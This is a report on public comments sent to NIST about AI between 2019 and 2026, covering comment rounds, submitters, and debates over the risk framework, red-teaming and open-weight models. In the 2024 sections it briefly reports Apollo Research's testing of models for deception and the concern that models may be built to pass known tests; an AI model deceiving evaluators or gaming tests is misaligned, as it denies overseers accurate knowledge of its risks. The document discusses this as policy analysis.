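# Public Comments to NIST on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2026

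## What NIST publishes and how to read it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineering association IEEE. Companies can choose whether to follow its guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). The central document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to managing AI risks that NIST started drafting in 2021 and published as version 1.0 in January 2023.

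NIST asks the public for comment before it writes guidance of this kind, and usually again once it has a draft. Since 2019 it has posted many of the replies on its website. They show what AI developers, trade associations, advocacy groups, researchers and private individuals told the government about AI, and when.

NIST cannot compel anyone to use its guidance, so it has a practical reason to ask people what they need before writing it. In the Federal Register (2021), the government's daily journal of official notices, NIST described the framework it wanted as consensus-driven and "likely to be widely adopted". It also needed facts, acknowledging in the same notice that defining trustworthy AI in testable ways "remains a work in progress" and asking organisations how they handle AI risks and where they lacked guidelines. Congress had told NIST to develop the framework with the public and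 private sectors. The 2024 rounds instead arose from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which gave NIST several AI documents to write.

### From notice to posting

NIST opens a round of comments with a notice. If there is no draft yet, the notice is a request for information (RFI), a list of questions with a deadline. Otherwise, NIST asks for comments on the draft. The work under Executive Order 14110 went through both stages. NIST (2023) published an RFI on December 21, 2023, with comments due on February 2, 2024, and by February 13 it had a page listing the replies. On April 29 it released four drafts. NIST (2024) gave the public until June 2 to comment and noted that answers to the RFI had informed three of the four. NIST revised one of the four, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, in July 2024 after receiving 57 comments (Dunietz, Latonero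 and Roberts, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the comments stayed online.

NIST's rule is to post comments as received, so the files are unlikely to contain trade secrets. In *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), the notice extending the deadline of the first AI round, NIST promised to post all relevant comments "without change or redaction". In 2021 it reserved the right to publish comments "unedited and in their entirety" and warned that it had no plans to remove personal details. It used the 2019 wording again in 2026. The notices of December 2023 and May 2024 lack an equivalent phrase, but in both NIST refused comments submitted with a request for confidentiality and told senders that their submissions would become part of the public record.

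NIST said in 2019 and 2021 that it would not consider comments containing threats or profanity, and its notices usually warn that it may disregard late ones. It has still published some late comments. A dozen entries on the Executive Order list are dated after the deadline, the last of them February 8, and the 2019 list ends with a comment from Silicon Valley Robotics that NIST marked as late. For the Executive Order RFI, NIST also limited submissions to 25 pages and asked senders to identify any AI-generated material.

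NIST sometimes posts the email a comment arrived in. Google (2021) emailed its comment on the AI RMF, and NIST posted the covering email, including the sender, subject line and time sent, along with Google's formal letter as a separate attachment.

### The comment pages

Six pages on NIST's site cover the main comment rounds from 2019 to 2024, and two of them have numbered rows. *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has rows numbered 1 to 106. The Executive Order page restarts the numbering under each letter of the alphabet, for a total of 242 rows.

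The entries on the other four pages have to be counted by hand. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* has 97 entries, in two columns of 49 lines with one blank cell. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* are single-column lists of 90 and 76 submitters. The last page covers the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and other content. A text copy of NIST's list for that page has 82 rows, which is probably an undercount.

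Each row in the table below counts once, regardless of how many files or signatories it has, and repeat entries are included. The last column shows the results of a check for eleven companies that build or distribute AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The deadline for comments on the first AI RMF draft comes from a law firm's summary, Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022).

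| Round | Dates | Entries | AI developers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards RFI | Notice May 1, 2019; comments due June 10, 2019 | 97 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| AI RMF RFI | Notice July 29, 2021; entries dated up to September 15, 2021 | 106 | DeepMind, Google, IBM, Microsoft |
| AI RMF first draft | Comments due April 29, 2022 | 90 | Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI |
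| AI RMF second draft | List created November 8, 2022 | 76 | Amazon Web Services, DeepMind, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft |
| Executive Order 14110 RFI | Notice December 21, 2023; comments due February 2, 2024 | 242 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Generative AI Profile draft | Draft April 29, 2024; comments due June 2, 2024 | 82 or more | Amazon, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (Google unclear) |

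NIST's original deadline for the 2021 comments was August 19, but more than forty of the 106 entries are dated September 15, so the deadline in practice was evidently later.

Anthropic does not appear on any of the lists before 2024. It was founded in 2021, so it could not have commented in 2019, but it was operating during all three AI RMF rounds. OpenAI is listed in 2019, on the first 2022 draft and in both 2024 rounds. DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, has its own entry alongside Google's in 2021 and on the second 2022 draft. Microsoft is the only one of the eleven companies with an entry in every round.

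A company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it had nothing to say. OpenAI has no entry in 2021, but one of its co-founders, John Schulman, signed a comment that year with four other researchers, and NIST listed it under their names. Trade associations also write on behalf of their members. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, has an entry in all six rounds.

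Anthropic and Google are both missing from the Generative AI Profile list. Anthropic probably did not comment on the Profile, since the section for the letter A, where its name would be, has 13 entries. Google may have commented, because the text copy of the list has no section for G at all. Text copies of the lists for two other drafts from the same day each have a row with a date and no name at about the place where Google would fall, and Google did comment on a third.

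NIST posted separate lists of comments for the three drafts released alongside the Profile, and all three lists are still available. For the guide to secure software development, NIST (2024) lists at least 25 submitters, including Google, IBM and OpenAI. The page's index also includes the letters A, M and U, but the text copy has no entries under them. For the report on synthetic content, meaning images, audio and text generated by AI, NIST's list has 48 rows. For the global standards plan, it has 38 entries, including Microsoft and OpenAI, but Dunietz and colleagues report 57 comments, so at least some of these counts are minimums.

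A smaller 2019 round also has its own page. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 entries on the draft federal plan for AI standards, which followed the first RFI. Microsoft and IBM are listed, but OpenAI and Google are not.

The series has a gap at the concept paper of December 2021, a short outline of the AI RMF that came between the RFI and the first draft. NIST (2021) asked for feedback by email by January 25, 2022, but a search found no list of the replies on its site. Some replies are on the commenters' own websites, including *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, from CSER researchers at the University of Cambridge.

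### What a row stands for

The entry counts only roughly match the number of commenters. On the 2019 list, the Software & Information Industry Association has three rows, and one contributor, Ron Rudnicki, has three under his own name and shares a fourth. On the first-draft list, the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery appears twice, once under A and once under U, with its name in a different order. Checkfor.ai has two rows on the Executive Order list, while twenty US states share one row there.

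Attachments also complicate the count. In 2021 NIST usually listed them in brackets after the submitter's name, so one row can link to several files. But it gave a separate row to the policy principles that ACT | The App Association sent with its comment that year. Readers have to open the links to count the documents.

The Executive Order list has 13 anonymous entries, the 2021 list has three and the first-draft list has two. The lists do not show whether these came from individuals or companies, or whether one person submitted more than one.

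NIST may also remove a comment after posting it. Row 83 of the 2021 list belongs to Queer in AI, an advocacy group for queer researchers in AI, with a note that NIST removed the comment at the group's request. The row still counts towards the 106, but the comment is no longer available there. The group commented again in both 2024 rounds.

The dates on NIST's lists are only reliable enough to place a comment in a round. The two 2022 lists have no dates. One entry on the Executive Order list is dated January 16, 2023, nine months before the order was issued, and another is dated November 2023, before NIST had published its questions. One entry on the list for the 2019 draft plan is dated 2013. These look like typing errors, and the letter itself usually has the correct date.

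Some entries also appear to be missing. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, announced that it had commented on two of the four April 2024 drafts, but it appears only on the list for the standards plan. That list dates the comment June 2, while PSC (2024) dates it May 31. NIST may have left out the other comment, or it may have been lost in the text copy, so it is worth checking an organization's own website before concluding that it did not comment.

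### The move to regulations.gov

Through 2024, NIST accepted comments in more than one way: by post and email in 2019, by email and through regulations.gov, the federal government's comment portal, for the 2021 RFI, and by all three in the two 2024 rounds. Each notice on the portal has a docket, a numbered file that holds the notice and its comments.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for advanced AI, narrowed this to one channel when it requested comments on the security of AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools beyond producing text or images. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) directed commenters to docket NIST-2025-0035 and ruled out post, fax and email. It promised to post the comments in that docket and didn't mention a list on NIST's own site,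 so a reader looking for them should start at the portal. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest by the think tank Technology Policy Institute, covers comments from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

The lists on NIST's own site may have stopped earlier than that. Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025*, an index of the agency's notices, includes a January 2025 request for comments on draft guidance about the misuse of AI models, but a search of NIST's site found no matching list.

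NIST has also given two different docket numbers for the same RFI. In its December 2023 notice, it told commenters to search for NIST-2023-0309, but in its May 2024 notice it gave the docket as NIST-2023-0009. The first number is probably a mistake, since it ends in the same four digits as the December notice's internal reference, 231218-0309, so the later number is the one to try.

### Following one organisation through the rounds

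The quickest route to a particular comment is often its file name. NIST stores the submissions as separate files, and for the AI RMF rounds the names follow a pattern:

- `ai-rmf-rfi-comments-` for the 2021 RFI
- `1st-draft-ai-rmf-comments-` for the first 2022 draft
- `ai-rmf-2nd-draft-comments-` for the second 2022 draft

The submitter's name comes after the last hyphen, so a web search for the opening string plus a name will often find the file. For the Executive Order RFI, the string would be `ai-eo-14110-rfi-comments-`, but no file with that name turned up, so NIST's alphabetical page is a better starting point.

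The submitter's name is unreliable because NIST did not standardise it. The file name for ITI (2021) ends in "iti". NIST filed ITI's letter on the first draft under "industry-technology-institute-iti-council", which is not the organisation's name, and its letter on the second draft under "information-technology-industry-council-iti". A search for the full name alone would miss two of the three. The lists also vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is under C on most of them but under G for the first draft.

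One letter often leads to a commenter's others, because regular commenters cite their earlier submissions. This helps with letters from a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which appear under different names. The file for UC Berkeley (2021) has the university's name, but NIST lists UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) under R, for "Researchers Affiliated with UC Berkeley". In their second-draft letter, the researchers give the months of all three earlier comments, including one from January 2022 on the concept paper, the round for which NIST seems to have no list. ITI's letters also refer to a concept paper comment.

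However, a university's name on a list may refer to any group within it. In 2019, three Berkeley entries came from a policy laboratory, an AI research centre and a postdoctoral scholar (who has two rows). It is worth opening the file to see who signed before assuming that two entries come from the same source.

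## Comments on AI standards and the risk framework, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019, an executive order directed NIST to plan how federal agencies should help develop technical standards for AI, meaning agreed definitions, specifications and test methods. NIST opened its first round of public comment on AI that May with a request for information (RFI). It asked which AI standards and tools existed or were being developed, what was missing, and what federal agencies should do.

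NIST's list includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also includes a joint submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and some researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and researchers from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity commented again in 2022, pressing NIST about catastrophic risks.

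IEEE-USA (2019), the US arm of the engineering association, argued that the federal government should help guide the American standards system because no single organisation controls it. Agencies could use their buying power to establish standards for safety, security, transparency and algorithmic bias, and they should assign qualified staff to standards work. IEEE-USA also wanted NIST to pool data, methods and models for performance benchmarks. It had a stake in the matter because IEEE writes standards itself. The letter lists 17 AI-related projects in development, including one on measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems and one on making such systems fail safely.

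NIST released a draft plan for federal engagement in AI standards in July 2019 and the final version on August 9. In the accompanying release, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, NIST's main recommendations were that the government "commit to deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in standards work, improve coordination and expertise across agencies, fund research on trustworthiness, and work with companies and other countries. NIST also called for benchmarks and evaluations.

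Much of this matches what IEEE-USA had asked for, except on procurement. IEEE-USA wanted federal purchasing to help establish standards, while NIST told agencies to be flexible about which standards they used when buying or regulating. The overlap is weak evidence that the letter had any effect, because the executive order had already called for standards that promote public trust, and NIST also held a workshop and took comments on the draft.

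### How firm the framework should be

In July 2021 NIST issued a request for information on its AI Risk Management Framework. It covered twelve topics, including the greatest challenges in managing AI risks, what makes a system trustworthy, and whether the framework should deal with governance and redress. NIST also said the framework should be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", so it would describe results to aim for and leave the method to each organisation.

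Business groups that argued for flexibility were therefore defending a choice NIST had already made. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) called a prescriptive, one-size-fits-all framework "particularly ill-suited for AI" and recommended a "risk triage" to separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones. It asked NIST not to set requirements yet for explainability or auditability, which it considered immature, and to focus for now on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination.

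The Chamber also objected to NIST listing "avoiding" as a possible response to a risk. "Avoiding risk is an infeasible metric for any technology," it wrote. The Chamber seems to have misread the term. In risk management, avoiding a risk usually means dropping the activity that creates it, which an organisation can do. A group of UC Berkeley researchers wanted NIST to encourage organisations to drop AI systems with unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety.

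ITI also warned that a prescriptive approach could stifle innovation. Both ITI and the Chamber, whose letter is dated a week later, recommended "policy prototyping", in which companies and officials try out a draft framework before its release. They described it in nearly the same sentences. They also wrote, in similar words, that NIST should not let unmeasurable risks hold back innovation. The two groups may have worked from a shared draft, so it would be a mistake to count these passages as independent opinions.

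Others doubted that voluntary guidance would be enough. In 2021 the Berkeley researchers asked for independent audits, complaint and redress mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggested pairing the framework with other measures, such as certification before deployment in high-risk settings. The US policy committee of ACM, the computing society, accepted the case for flexibility but worried that a voluntary framework would not be enough to secure trust.

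ACM's committee commented on the December 2021 concept paper. One phrase it quoted from the paper, that a framework could "create and safeguard trust at the heart of AI-driven systems", also appears in the Chamber's letter from three months earlier. NIST may have taken the phrase from the Chamber, or both may have taken it from an earlier text such as the RFI.

Civil rights and privacy groups also commented, including Color of Change and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in 2021. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties group, welcomed changes NIST had made in the second draft in response to comments on the first.

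A few commenters looked for a middle way. In *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI*, written for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) wanted a framework focused on outcomes, but argued that organisations can only implement a principle if they can measure it. A company could demonstrate accountability, for example, with a documented governance structure that assigns it by role. They suggested a maturity model, a scale for rating how developed an organisation's practices are. Englander, Wang and two colleagues (2021) also proposed one, and the Chamber thought examples might be helpful.

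NIST considered "implementation tiers" in the concept paper but left them out of the first draft. UC Berkeley supported the omission in April 2022, saying that tiers would have little value for many users and that people might confuse them with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. The final version doesn't have them either. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which NIST divides into categories and subcategories.

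The supporters of flexibility mostly got the structure they wanted. NIST describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as voluntary and says that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. The agency also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", which is close to the Chamber's complaint. NIST also adopted some of the other side's language, calling the framework "rights-preserving".

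### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The Berkeley researchers' 2021 letter covered risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and the risk of global catastrophe. They cited a definition of global catastrophe that includes events with millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. They were particularly concerned about general-purpose models such as GPT-3, because a flaw in one model could make the many applications that depend on it fail together, including in critical infrastructure. They wanted the first version of the framework to consider long-term risks because near-term decisions could affect them.

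Englander and Wang were blunter, writing in their submission that there was "very little serious government-level discussion" of catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI, and that decision makers often dismissed the idea as science fiction without looking at the arguments. They called technology races perhaps the greatest factor in AI risk, because competing companies or countries have an incentive to cut corners on safety, and they raised the possibility of treaties.

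Several of the letters combine concern about discrimination today with concern about catastrophe later. Englander and Wang argued that a facial recognition system that performs poorly on Black faces does not meet its requirements, so NIST should make preventing discrimination part of the definition of a working system. The Berkeley researchers thought the different kinds of risk would make one another worse, and asked NIST to deal with all of them.

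The clearer disagreement was over what to do about uncertainty. ITI wrote that AI harms were "still largely undetermined", and feared that early restrictions would block useful applications. The Berkeley researchers concluded nearly the opposite, that NIST should prompt organisations to look for events that are new, unlikely or outside their direct responsibility, because organisations tend to overlook them. Nobody had precise probabilities, but neither position required them.

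NIST's October 2021 summary of the 106 responses confuses the two camps. Endnote 4 attributes a passage on global catastrophe to the Chamber of Commerce, but the Chamber's letter never mentions catastrophe. The gravest risks it names are to safety, privacy and human rights.

In its summary, NIST probably swapped two credits by mistake. It credits the Chamber, a business lobby, with a warning about global catastrophe that evidently came from Berkeley. In its letter, Berkeley repeatedly asks NIST to include "risks to large numbers of people caused by AI accidents, misuse, or unintended impacts". NIST also credits Berkeley with the phrase "safe, ethical, and effective", which is in the Chamber's letter but not in Berkeley's. It is safer to quote the letters themselves than to rely on the summary.

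Two months after the summary, NIST included catastrophic risk in the concept paper, mentioning "low probability, high consequence effects" and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning that they should do what people intend. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the mention of catastrophic scenarios, and ACM's committee agreed with the passage.

The passage was missing from the first draft in 2022, and at least three groups commented on the omission. UC Berkeley asked NIST to adapt the passage or put it back. The Future of Life Institute wanted the idea restored in version 1.0. The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that even if catastrophes were unlikely, their potential impact "warrants significant attention".

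The Berkeley and Governance of AI letters used the same precedent. NIST's general guide to risk assessment, written for information security, already has an impact scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect". Berkeley pointed out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers readers to a catalogue of security controls, which refers them to that guide. This was a good argument to use on NIST because it made the request look consistent with existing practice, though it did not establish how likely an AI catastrophe was.

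Some of the people making these requests signed more than one letter, so a count of the letters overstates how many people were behind them. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, commented in 2021 with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman, Thomas Dietterich and Jacob Steinhardt, and signed both of the Berkeley group's letters on the 2022 drafts. Several organisations cared about the subject, and the NIST list for 2021 also includes the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

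### Who along the supply chain is responsible

Many AI products use a model that another company trained. The developer knows more about how the model was built, while the company deploying it knows more about how people will use it, so commenters wanted NIST to be clearer about each one's role. In April 2022, UC Berkeley researchers asked NIST to distinguish "upstream" developers, such as OpenAI with GPT-3, from "downstream" developers who build applications on top of their models. They also wanted it to recognise data workers, who are often outsourced but whose decisions affect what a system learns.

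They had a related objection to the phrase "intended use". A general-purpose model has many uses, and a developer who assesses only one could miss both benefits and dangers. They recommended plural terms throughout and wanted organisations to routinely identify likely misuses when assessing risk.

In its comment on the second draft, ITI asked NIST for the third time to say more about the stages after a system's release, including its retirement, when different risks may appear. Amazon Web Services provided a table comparing the draft with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. For example, the table matches the standard's step for identifying risks to NIST's Map function and its step for treating them to Manage. Such a comparison helps a company that wants to satisfy both documents with one internal process.

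In version 1.0, NIST wrote that all the organisations involved "share responsibilities" for making a system trustworthy, and that each should manage the risks in what it develops, deploys or uses. NIST acknowledged that a developer and a deployer may see risks differently, and that the developer may not be open about how it measured them. But NIST didn't recommend what to do when a deployer needs information that the developer won't share. It could have done so in a voluntary framework, even without the power to enforce the recommendation.

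### The Berkeley requests and the final text

The Berkeley researchers' letters are a good test of whether comments changed the framework, because the researchers wrote in September 2021 and in January, April and September 2022, and often proposed exact replacement wording. The January letter is from the concept paper round, which is not listed, so the comparison depends on the other three. The last of these is UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). The Playbook is a companion document that suggests actions for each part of the framework.

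| Request | Letter | Result in AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a system's generality, the breadth of its possible uses, as a factor in trustworthiness | September 2021 | Not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI |
| Explain how and when NIST will update the framework | September 2021 | Numbered versions, with a formal review no later than 2028 |
| Reconsider the split between "technical" and "socio-technical" characteristics | April 2022 | One combined list; NIST had dropped the split in the second draft |
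| Make clear that harms to society and the environment count | April 2022 | Both named in the definition of harm |
| Give example thresholds for unacceptable risk | April 2022 | No example thresholds in the section on risk tolerance |
| Replace the phrase "trustworthy characteristics" | September 2022 | "Trustworthiness characteristics", one of the two suggested replacements, appears |
| Reword a sentence on emergent risks | September 2022 | Suggested wording used |

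The last row is the strongest evidence. In the second draft, NIST wrote that organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks". The researchers thought this might not be accurate, and suggested "Organizations' risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks". The same words appear in version 1.0, published four months later. It is much more likely that NIST took them from the letter than that somebody else proposed them. The change was small. NIST replaced a guess about what organisations want with a statement about what would help them, and neither version is an instruction.

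Other matches are harder to attribute. The Chamber of Commerce also wanted regular reviews with stakeholder input, and NIST had said in the RFI that the framework would be a "living document". The review clause could therefore be a response to either letter or to neither. NIST has since started a revision, ahead of the 2028 date. According to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 "is being updated".

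NIST sometimes removed text the researchers objected to without using their replacement. The first draft described the framework as responding to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". The researchers considered this inadequate for catastrophic and irreversible hazards that people had already identified, and pointed out that the draft itself had procedures for identifying known risks. They proposed a different ending to the sentence, but in version 1.0 NIST says only that the framework "is designed to address new risks as they emerge".

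NIST partly met the request to restore the concept paper's passage on catastrophe. That passage had singled out effects that were "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". In the executive summary of version 1.0, NIST brought back all four terms but no longer emphasized rare disasters, because it paired each term with its opposite and said AI risks can be short-term or long-term, likely or unlikely, and so on.

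The researchers also offered NIST a large amount of text for the Playbook. Some of it came directly from *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a paper by four of the letter's five signatories, which they also asked NIST to cite. In one passage, they advised organisations to look for possible misuse at every major stage, from planning to decommissioning, and to include security staff in the work. In another, they listed ways that harm could build up across society, such as the same bias affecting large numbers of people. NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently, so anyone checking whether it used this text would need to compare successive versions.

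The most consequential passage concerns stopping development. In the first draft, NIST suggested that managers consider whether an AI system should be built or deployed "at all". In April 2022 the researchers asked NIST to keep and expand this, repeating their 2021 request that organisations consider "entirely avoiding" systems with unacceptable risks. NIST went further in the second draft that August. It wrote that where severe harms were occurring, negative impacts were imminent or catastrophic risks were present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation had sufficiently mitigated the risks.

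The researchers quote that sentence in their September letter and ask NIST to keep it, so the letter cannot have been its source. NIST kept a provision for stopping development where catastrophic risks are present. The April letter may have contributed to it, and the timing fits, but the researchers had asked only that organisations consider avoiding such systems, and NIST's wording was different and stronger. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI had also asked for more on catastrophic risks in the same round, and NIST had raised the subject itself in the concept paper.

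## Comments under Executive Order 14110, 2024

In its December 2023 RFI, NIST asked for help with its assignments under three sections of Executive Order 14110. Section 4.1 called for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, and guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The red-teaming guidelines were especially for developers of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Section 4.5 called for a report on reducing the risks of synthetic content, and section 11 called for a plan, due within 270 days, to promote AI standards internationally.

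NIST asked more specific questions than it had in 2021. It asked how to measure whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats worse, who should sit on a red team, whether small organisations could afford one, and how well labels on synthetic content survive editing. It also asked about bias, gender-based violence and interference with democratic processes.

The commenters were also more varied. NIST's list includes most of the leading AI developers, National Nurses United, Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, the American Psychological Association, and three music industry associations, which sent a joint comment. Several of the AI safety groups, including Apollo Research and Control AI, did not exist in 2021.

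Business groups thought NIST was moving too fast. Twelve associations signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request*, which asked for another 60 days. NIST refused, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained in its comment that haste can lead to "sloppy and ill-informed policy developments".

### Who should test a model

Commenters who wrote about red-teaming generally favoured it, but they disagreed about who should do it. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes how the company recruits outside experts to probe its models before release, sometimes before it has added safety measures. OpenAI acknowledged that red-teaming alone "will not quantify the probability or propensity" of harmful output, or its severity, because the experts look for many kinds of problem and do not measure any of them closely. It suggested using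 the experts' findings as a starting point for larger sets of test cases, which experts could label and developers could use to evaluate later models.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) called it insufficient for developers to choose their own testers, because of "inadequate standardization, conflicts of interest, and lack of expertise". The institute wanted external red-teaming of every dual-use foundation model, ideally by the government and otherwise by auditors who met NIST's criteria for expertise and independence.

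Apollo Research, a start-up that tests models for deception, argued that red-teamers should be independent of the developer. It said developers who know the tests may build a model to pass them, perhaps unintentionally, without removing the underlying risk. Apollo also cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised how much of the safety assurance Boeing did itself. Apollo stood to gain from more demand for independent testing, but its point about developers learning the tests is still valid. The Boeing comparison is weaker because Boeing was doing work on behalf of a regulator with legal powers, and AI had no such regulator.

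BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Adobe, wanted NIST to accept internal red-teaming because the work can involve confidential information. It also wanted to reserve red-teaming for systems with significant risks, because of the cost. Supporters of external red-teaming proposed ways to protect confidential information, though neither proposal would make testing cheaper. The Future of Life Institute suggested on-site testing and nondisclosure agreements, and Apollo suggested secure platforms on which the evaluator cannot steal the model and the developer cannot see the tests.

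Evaluators' access to models was a related problem. Apollo wrote that a normal connection to a model is enough for some tests, but that evaluators sometimes need to retrain the model to find out how close it is to gaining a dangerous ability. They may also need a version without guardrails to tell whether the model can't do something or is only refusing. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* that decisions about training and deployment "should not be left solely to developers". The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but wrote in their own names. The policy institute IAPS gave a similar list of what outside testers need in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024): access, independence, expertise and resources.

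Not all developers shared BSA's view. In June 2023 Anthropic (2023) had urged another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to make external red-teaming mandatory before the release of advanced models, and named NIST as a possible tester. In its policy post *Third-party testing*, the company said it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement. Anthropic's position on this question was closer to the Future of Life Institute's than to BSA's.

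Security specialists worried instead that companies would treat red-teaming as a substitute for other safeguards. The Hacking Policy Council called testing "only one component of a security and trustworthiness program", alongside risk assessment and incident response plans. HackerOne (2024), which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, made a similar point and suggested bounties for finding bias.

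### Open-weight models

An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so anyone can run or modify it. The order gave the main policy question about these models to NTIA, which received more than 300 comments on it (NTIA, 2024). But NIST's guidance would apply to open-weight models too, and NIST had asked about them in the synthetic content part of the RFI.

The Future of Life Institute wanted the generative AI companion to include specific guidance on releasing such models. It argued that anyone can remove the safeguards with a little further training, which it called "relatively trivial", so NIST could not expect to control what later developers did. Schuett and colleagues also worried that models could spread quickly and that users could get around the safeguards.

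Meta (2024) argued for openness in its comment to NTIA that March. It said that its licence prohibits a range of harmful uses and that it had sometimes withheld a tool because the risks were too high. It also argued that closed models have limitations. Meta wanted NTIA and NIST to standardise threat models and evaluations so that companies could measure risk consistently and use common thresholds when deciding "how and whether" to release a model.

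The licence is a weak reply to the Future of Life Institute, because terms of use are unlikely to deter somebody planning a crime. Meta's request for thresholds is a better reply. Meta concedes that some models may be too dangerous to release and asks that the decision depend on a test result. This works only if the test also covers what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards, which is why Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to retrain models.

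OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, said that evaluators should compare the risk from an AI system with the risk that already exists without it, for example from internet searches. This principle helps the defenders of open models. *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, by the technology think tank TechFreedom, makes a similar argument about later NIST drafts under the order. TechFreedom wanted NIST to adopt NTIA's approach of weighing the additional risks of open models against their benefits.

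The Future of Life Institute also wanted to change one word in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under the order, a model had to be large and general-purpose *and* either have dangerous abilities or be easy to modify to have them. The institute proposed replacing that "and" with "or", which would have extended the definition to cover dangerous models that are small and specialised, but also every large general-purpose model, dangerous or not. Schuett and colleagues wanted the burden to be proportionate to a model's impact, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide.

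### Whether anyone could measure the risks

OpenAI had just finished a study that shows how hard the measurements were. It randomly assigned biology experts and students to use the internet and other existing sources, either with or without GPT-4. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in access to information about creating biological threats, too small to be conclusive. It warned NIST that such studies are expensive and that nobody yet knew how much extra information would significantly increase the danger.

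Schuett and colleagues nevertheless wanted developers to estimate probabilities and set limits in advance. A developer could say, for instance, that it would deploy a model only if doing so raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. They pointed out that nuclear operators must follow detailed rules and also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year. They admitted that the methods for estimating AI risk were still being developed. OpenAI's result suggests that a figure like 0.1% would have rested mostly on expert judgement in 2024, though outsiders would at least have known what risk the company was willing to take.

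Apollo acknowledged weaknesses in its own field. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability or the test may be poor, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change the result. In its work on deception, Apollo had given a model a private space to write out its reasoning, then worried that this was prompting the model to play the part of a deceiver, so it repeated the experiment without the space. Apollo still did not want NIST to wait, because without independent guidance the industry could settle on a standard that was too low.

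Gruetzemacher et al. (2024) described several competing schools of AI testing, including one that aims to certify systems through precise measurement, one built on benchmarks, and a newer one from cybersecurity that looks for unexpected dangerous abilities. People from these schools could use the same word for different things. *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, draws on an earlier CSET piece about what AI red-teaming means. Apollo offered NIST a set of definitions.

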